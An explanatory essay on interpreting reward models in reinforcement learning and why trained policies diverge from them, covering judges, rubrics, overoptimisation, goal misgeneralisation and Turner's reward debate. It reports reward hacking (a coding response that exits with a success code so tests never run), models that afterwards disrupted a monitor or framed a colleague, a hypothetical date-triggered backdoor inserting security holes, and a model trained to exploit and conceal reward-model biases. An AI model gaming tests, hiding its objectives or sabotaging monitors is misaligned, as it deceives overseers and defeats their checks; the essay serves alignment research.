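A generative judge is a language model, so interpreting it raises the same difficulties as interpreting a policy. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a judge from DeepSeek that reads a prompt and several responses, writes principles for judging them, criticises each response and then gives scores. DeepSeek trains the judge with reinforcement learning, which rewards it when its scores agree with the correct scores about which response is best.

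Unlike a scalar reward model, the judge writes a criticism, but this may not explain its scores, because its training reward depends only on the scores. A judge that gave the right score would receive the same reward even if its written reasons differed from the ones that produced the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge in a similar way, checking the fields that contain scores and extracted values but leaving the free-form reasoning unsupervised. A researcher would have to test the stated reasons, for example by editing responses as *RewardExplainer* does.

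The judge's own standards come from other networks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, several leading language models score each response, and the judge learns to reproduce the median score. To fully explain what the policy is rewarded for, a researcher would have to explain both the judge and the models that taught it.

Razin and colleagues describe a simpler type of judge, which is asked whether a response is good and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward. It writes no criticism, and a researcher could study the margin of "Yes" over "No" along a single fixed direction, much as with a reward head. In their analysis, this type generalised like an ordinary reward model.

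### Rubrics and the models that apply them

A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that each criterion make sense on its own, that more important ones carry more weight, and that some describe mistakes to avoid. A rubric for the panicking presenter might give 2 points for acknowledging the panic and 3 for suggesting one practical step, and subtract 2 for lecturing about time management. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the sum of the points.

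The rubric can be read without interpretability tools. Here the developers write or generate it and it directly determines the reward, whereas ARGO's rubrics only imitate an opaque reward model. A judge must still apply the rubric, so *Autorubric* (2026) calls such rewards interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. The paper reports training a small language model on prompts with about seven expert criteria each, using one of Google's Gemini models as the judge.

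Training pushes the policy to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which may differ from what the rubric's author meant. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this gap by having a panel of stronger models mark the same responses with the same rubric. The paper tracks during training how many criteria the judge accepts and the panel rejects. This method can find the judge's errors without access to its internals, but it misses errors that the panel shares and can't reveal that the rubric left out something important.

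*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* limits the judge's role when a criterion has a definite answer. The judge only extracts a value from the response, and that value can then be checked. For vaguer criteria, the judge still decides how much credit to give. Someone reading the rubric could therefore be fairly sure what the definite criteria reward, but much less sure about the vaguer ones.

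### Rewards computed by a program

When a reward is verifiable, a researcher can read the training objective in the program that computes the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training language models, describes this as a main advantage, because developers can reason about what they are training the model to do. The program also gives the same score every time and takes almost no compute to run. The main limitation is that there is usually no such program for scoring open-ended helpfulness.

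Reading a reward program can reveal faults that would be hard to find in a neural network. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts lists, and the tests try it on three lists. A careful reader can see, without training a policy, that a function that just returns three stored answers would earn full reward. Similarly, a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem will accept a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds criteria to penalise such reasoning.

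Even when code is readable, there can be too much of it to read. GLM-5's developers built more than 10,000 environments with automatic checks for software engineering alone. Each environment has its own tests, and the policy could learn a bad habit from a fault in a few hundred environments. With a set that large, reviewers would have to read samples or search for known types of fault.

Even a short, fully understood reward may not explain what a policy gains from training. *Sailing by the Stars* reports a finding that random and incorrect rewards worked as well as correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. Someone who knew that a reward was random would have no reason to expect that training on it would improve the model at mathematics.

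DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, had a simple training objective. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a reward with two parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between the right markers. The policy became good at reasoning, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. Someone reading the reward function could see that it didn't require the reasoning to stay in one language, but could not tell from it that the policy would start mixing them.

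## How policies diverge from their reward models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to mix languages, which its reward neither encouraged nor penalized. A thought experiment shows how serious such a gap between reward and policy could be. Suppose developers train two policies, A and B, on the same prompts with the same reward model. The policies write identical responses to every training prompt, so they earn identical rewards. But policy B contains an extra rule, never triggered in training, to write code with a hidden security hole if the prompt mentions a date after 2030.

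Policies A and B have the same reward model, so a researcher who could fully explain every score it gives still couldn't tell them apart with that explanation alone. The researcher would have to try a prompt with a later date or find the date check inside policy B.

This doesn't show that such policies are common. Nothing in the rewards would have led B to learn its rule, so the rule would have to come from somewhere else, such as text that someone planted in the pretraining data. The reward model could still be useful after deployment. If it gives insecure code low scores, running it on B's new responses would expose the problem, though this wouldn't require understanding the reward model's internals.

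Less contrived policies can differ from what their reward models favour in at least four ways:

| What happened in training | How the reward model scores the unwanted behaviour | What studying the reward model can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy exploited a flaw in the reward model | Highly | The flaw | Which flaws the policy will find |
| The policy learned a different rule that earned the same reward | Poorly, once the situation changes | What training rewarded | Which rule the policy learned |
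| Training ended before the policy had learned what the reward model favours | Poorly | What more training would encourage | How far the policy got |
| Exploiting the reward changed the policy's behaviour elsewhere | Often not at all, because training never covered it | The flaw that started it | The behaviour elsewhere |

### Exploiting a flaw

To measure how much harm exploitation does, researchers have to compare a reward model's scores with people's real opinions, which are expensive to collect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model chose between pairs of responses, and its choices became the training data for smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy and recorded how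 the gold model scored the results.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The shape of the curve depended on the method of optimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the formulas that fitted best were:

- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)
- best-of-n selection: gold score = d(α − βd)

In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so the policy doesn't change. The number α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts the rise. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 responses, and it predicted the scores well when they tested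 it on up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation will eventually produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the errors are independent of true quality and both follow bell curves, selecting by the proxy's score favours some answers only because of lucky errors, but it still raises true quality.

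These results are encouraging for studying the reward model. The damage, measured by β, shrank smoothly as the proxy got larger, while the size of the policy hardly mattered. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence and with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. A researcher could therefore forecast roughly how misleading the proxy score will become without examining the policy, but could not tell from that forecast which flaw the policy exploits.

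Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and their gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment couldn't measure flaws in human judgement. They also warn that the formulas may fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

Later work found the same pattern in training methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

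### A different rule that earned the same reward

A policy trained on a correct reward can still learn to pursue something else, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrates this in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, since both had earned the same rewards throughout training.

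An agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident, so the failure is easy to miss in average results. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

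Langosco and colleagues produced similar failures with other kinds of ambiguity. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. They trained another agent in mazes where keys were scarce and rewarded it for using them to open chests. In mazes with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests.

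CoinRun's reward function shows that training rewards getting the coin. A reader who also knew the training levels might notice that going right would earn just as much, which would be a reason to change the levels. Even small changes can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went after it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the agent's failure to pursue the coin and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But once training is over, finding out which rule the policy learned requires examining the policy itself.

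Even a network trained alongside the policy may be a poor guide to the policy's behaviour. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a critic, which learns to predict how much reward the agent will earn. Langosco and colleagues studied an agent whose reward function rewarded reaching a coin, and found that the critic predicted high rewards near the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so and kept going right in all 114 trials, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The agent's behaviour therefore matched neither the reward function nor the critic's predictions.

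An agent that runs past a coin might recognise it and ignore it, or might not distinguish it from the background at all. Examining the agent's internals can help distinguish these cases when its behaviour can't. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin. Agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask a supervisor for help asked only after they had made mistakes. If nothing in the network represents the coin, a researcher can't correct the agent by amplifying a coin feature.

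### Training that stops short

Even without flaws or ambiguity, a policy may learn what its reward model favours so slowly that training ends first. Learning is slower when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. Suppose a policy usually writes one of three responses. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them perfectly, but such small differences change the policy only slowly.

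Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy learns slowly when its reward model gives its responses similar scores, however accurately the reward model ranks them. They measure the spread of the scores by the reward variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average variance across the training prompts. If the variance falls to a thousandth, this minimum time becomes ten times as long.

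To test the theory, they treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several substitutes. Five were ordinary reward models, which ranked pairs of the policy's own responses correctly between 59 and 66 per cent of the time. A sixth ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but gave likely responses very similar scores. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary ones. (The researchers put all the models on the same scale first, so the difference isn't just one of units.)

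Training on the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations are based on only six reward models, and the deliberately weakened model lowers the correlation for accuracy. In the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect substitute even worked better than training on ArmoRM's scores directly. With enough training the advantage disappeared, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the substitutes and could then fall.

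The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models and found that the best reward model depended on the language model. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but this didn't carry over to the true reward.

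An explanation of the reward model would therefore show which behavior training favors, but not how much a particular policy will change. Developers can estimate the variance in reward before training by sampling responses from the starting policy and scoring them, which takes little work and no interpretability tools but requires the policy.

### When exploiting a reward changes other behaviour

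Learning to exploit a flaw may also change how a policy behaves in unrelated situations. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also behaved badly in unrelated tests. This cheating is called reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the developers didn't intend. In an example from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the task is to write a function that checks whether one list contains another, but the response just ends the program with a success code. The tests never run, but the response can still pass because test programs often treat a normal exit as a pass.

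In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with openly available models. They built coding tasks vulnerable to three hacks. They gave some models prompts that described the hacks, with an instruction not to use them. They trained others beforehand on about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described the hacks. They then ran six tests for misaligned behaviour. The table shows four of the prompted runs with the clearest misalignment, and every document-trained run in which the model learned to hack.

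| Model | How it learned about the hacks | Average over six tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, no KL penalty | Prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, KL penalty | Prompt | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
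| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The behaviour was more uneven than the averages suggest. Framing a colleague accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points in the worst run. Golechha and colleagues gave comparison copies of the models the same training with the hacks disabled, to find out how much the hacking contributed. Among the document-trained models, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear because its comparison model had also become more misaligned. For two of the four models, the documents alone raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found this in their own models.

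Learning to hack didn't always make a model more misaligned in other ways. In one set of runs that combined the documents with the prompt, all four models learned to hack, but the largest, GPT-OSS 120B, became significantly less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the hacking is consistent but the wider misalignment is not.

Someone who inspected these rewards could have found the flaw by reading the test program. But they would have found no sign there that a model might frame a colleague, or that one model would do so far more often than another. The same reward can also have different effects. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that if the training prompt presents hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, models still learn to hack but the misalignment no longer spreads. In one such prompt, quoted in *Shallow Beliefs*, the developers say they are looking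 for weaknesses in their tests and ask the model to hack whenever it can. *Shallow Beliefs* also reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not protect models in this way.

Inoculation prompting comes close to the thought experiment about policies A and B. Two models can exploit the same flaw and earn the same reward but behave differently elsewhere because their training prompts differed.

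### Does reward become the policy's goal?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people misunderstand what reward does. They picture it as something the policy wants, like a biscuit for a dog. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for language models, the reward only controls how training changes the policy's parameters, θ:

change in θ ∝ (r(x, y) − r̄) · ∇ log π(y|x).

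The last factor, ∇ log π(y|x), is the direction of change that makes the response more likely. The reward r(x, y), minus an average r̄, sets the size and sign of the step. The policy writes its response before anyone computes the score, and the score isn't part of its input. According to Turner, a high reward strengthens whatever computations produced the response. If those computations amount to "go right", training strengthens them, even if the programmer intended the policy to go for a coin.

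Turner concluded that researchers should spend less effort designing a reward that would be safe to maximise, because training is unlikely to produce a policy that maximises it. They should instead work out which computations a given training process will strengthen. Understanding the reward model would be only one part of that work.

Critics agreed that a policy need not adopt its reward as a goal, but several thought that capable policies often would. Suppose a policy understands where its scores come from and writes whatever it expects to score well. It will get more reward than a policy that simply tries to do the task whenever a worse answer scores higher than a better one. Training favours whatever gets more reward, so over time it should favour the reward-seeking policy.

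One answer is that training can only strengthen behaviour the policy tries. If doing the task and earning reward go together early on, the policy may come to aim at the task and never try actions that earn reward without doing it. The critics replied that this requires a reward that matches the task almost perfectly. Overoptimisation shows that learned reward models don't match it that well under heavy optimisation, which supports the critics on this point. But a policy can also find a flaw in the reward model by chance and learn to exploit it without representing reward.

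Other critics thought Turner had generalised too far. Some systems plan by predicting the results of their possible actions and choosing the action with the highest predicted value, so an estimate of reward does guide what they do. Researchers who had been writing about learned goals since 2019 said their work already assumed Turner's distinction, and that the remaining dispute was largely about whether to call the reward an "objective".

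If Turner is right, researchers can use the reward model to predict which responses training will encourage, but have to study the policy to learn why it produces them. If the critics are right about capable policies, flaws in the reward model become a better guide to how those policies behave, because the policies will search for the flaws. Even then, a policy's behaviour would depend on its internal model of the reward model, which may be wrong.

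### A policy with false beliefs about reward models

Anthropic created a policy of this kind for an auditing exercise in 2025. In an open replication, Anthropic followed the same three stages of training with Llama 3.3 70B. It first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and finally to conceal this behaviour when asked about it.

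The biases were invented, so nobody could have discovered them by studying real reward models. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which tests auditing methods on the replicated model, points out that outside reviewers can't recognise the exploits from the model's outputs alone. For example, a cake recipe that includes chocolate looks ordinary.

The policy also acted on biases that it had read about but had never been trained to exploit. One was that reward models prefer Spanish responses containing the name of a colour. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* takes such results as evidence that the policy has internalised a general aim of pleasing reward models. Auditing the training signal instead of the policy might reveal the exploits that training reinforced, but the signal contained no reward for exploiting the held-out biases.

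In the original exercise, four teams investigated the policy without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. They found useful evidence in several places, including the policy's internal activity (analysed with sparse autoencoders), conversations designed to draw out the behaviour, and the training data.

*Diff Mining* (2026) later recovered part of the objective from the replicated model by comparing its token scores before and after this training. The training had made tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases more likely. "AI" was among the top tokens, which fits the common theme. Colour words also appeared when the input was Spanish or multilingual text, although the developers had held that bias back. The method uses only the scores at the output layer, so it doesn't explain the computation inside the model. It also can't distinguish a bias the model acts on from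 one merely described in its training data.

The exercise shows that a policy can aim for high reward and still behave in ways that no one could predict by studying its reward model. Anthropic designed this policy to have a hidden objective, so the exercise isn't evidence that ordinary training produces one.

### Letting the reward model choose

The gap between reward model and policy is narrower in best-of-n selection, where the reward model chooses the response the user receives. This method doesn't update the policy's parameters, so training can't end too early or cause misalignment elsewhere. An explanation of how the reward model ranks the n candidates fully explains which one the user gets. Razin and colleagues also show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best for this method, however close together its scores are.

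The policy still generates the candidates. If it produces a good response 1 per cent of the time, 100 samples have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. If it never produces a good response, the reward model can only select the least bad one. If every candidate from Policy B after 2030 contained a security hole, the selected response would contain one too.

Best-of-n also limits how far a flaw can lead. The KL divergence between the selected responses and the policy's usual ones is, by the standard formula,

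KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. To reach a strange text that the policy writes once in a trillion attempts, the method would need around a trillion samples. Reinforcement learning can get there in stages, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence for the same amount of optimisation. When they instead compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

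Collecting more preference data makes selection safer, but the improvement is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much true quality can improve over the starting policy:

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, K is the permitted KL divergence, s is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. With p at 0.01 and no tight limit on K, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 times s. With 100 million, the limit rises to 5.4 times s. The formula also implies that developers should let K grow only with the logarithm of M, since a larger K adds risk without raising the limit on the gain.

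Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score rose almost exactly in line with √log M. With noise-free labels, this formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation, while a straight line in M explained about half. A plain logarithm did nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. They didn't train any policies by reinforcement learning or use human preferences.

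### Fixing flaws before training

Even if policies diverge from their reward models, defenders of reward-model interpretability can argue that the reward model is the better place to start, because flaws take less work to fix before training. A developer who finds that a reward model gives padded answers higher scores can correct it once, and every policy trained on it afterwards will benefit. If the developer finds the padding in a finished policy, they have to retrain or patch that policy, and other policies trained on the same reward model may also pad their answers.

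Automated searches make early checks more practical because, like searches that start from internal features, they need no trained policy. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. The search recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or invented content.

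The experiments on reward hacking give the defenders some support. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models the same way but with the hacks disabled, which was enough to lower misalignment significantly in the document-trained Olmo 32B. Closing the loophole did not require knowing how hacking would affect the model's other behaviour. But nobody seems to have measured how much effort it takes to find and fix the same flaw before and after training.

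A reward model may also have far more flaws than a developer can fix, and a policy's own responses are good evidence of which ones matter. Gao and colleagues considered what would happen if developers repeatedly trained a new reward model on fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. If α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances d add up, splitting the training into k rounds raises the final gold score by

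β · d · log k.

By their formula, four rounds would add about 2.8 points with β at 0.2 and d at 10, though they expect it to break down when the rounds become too short. In such a scheme, developers inspect the reward model before each round and use the policy's responses from the previous round to decide what to look for.

Fixing the reward early does not help when a policy learns the wrong rule from a correct reward. CoinRun's reward had no mistake to fix, but moving the coin in a few of the levels before training would have been an easy remedy.
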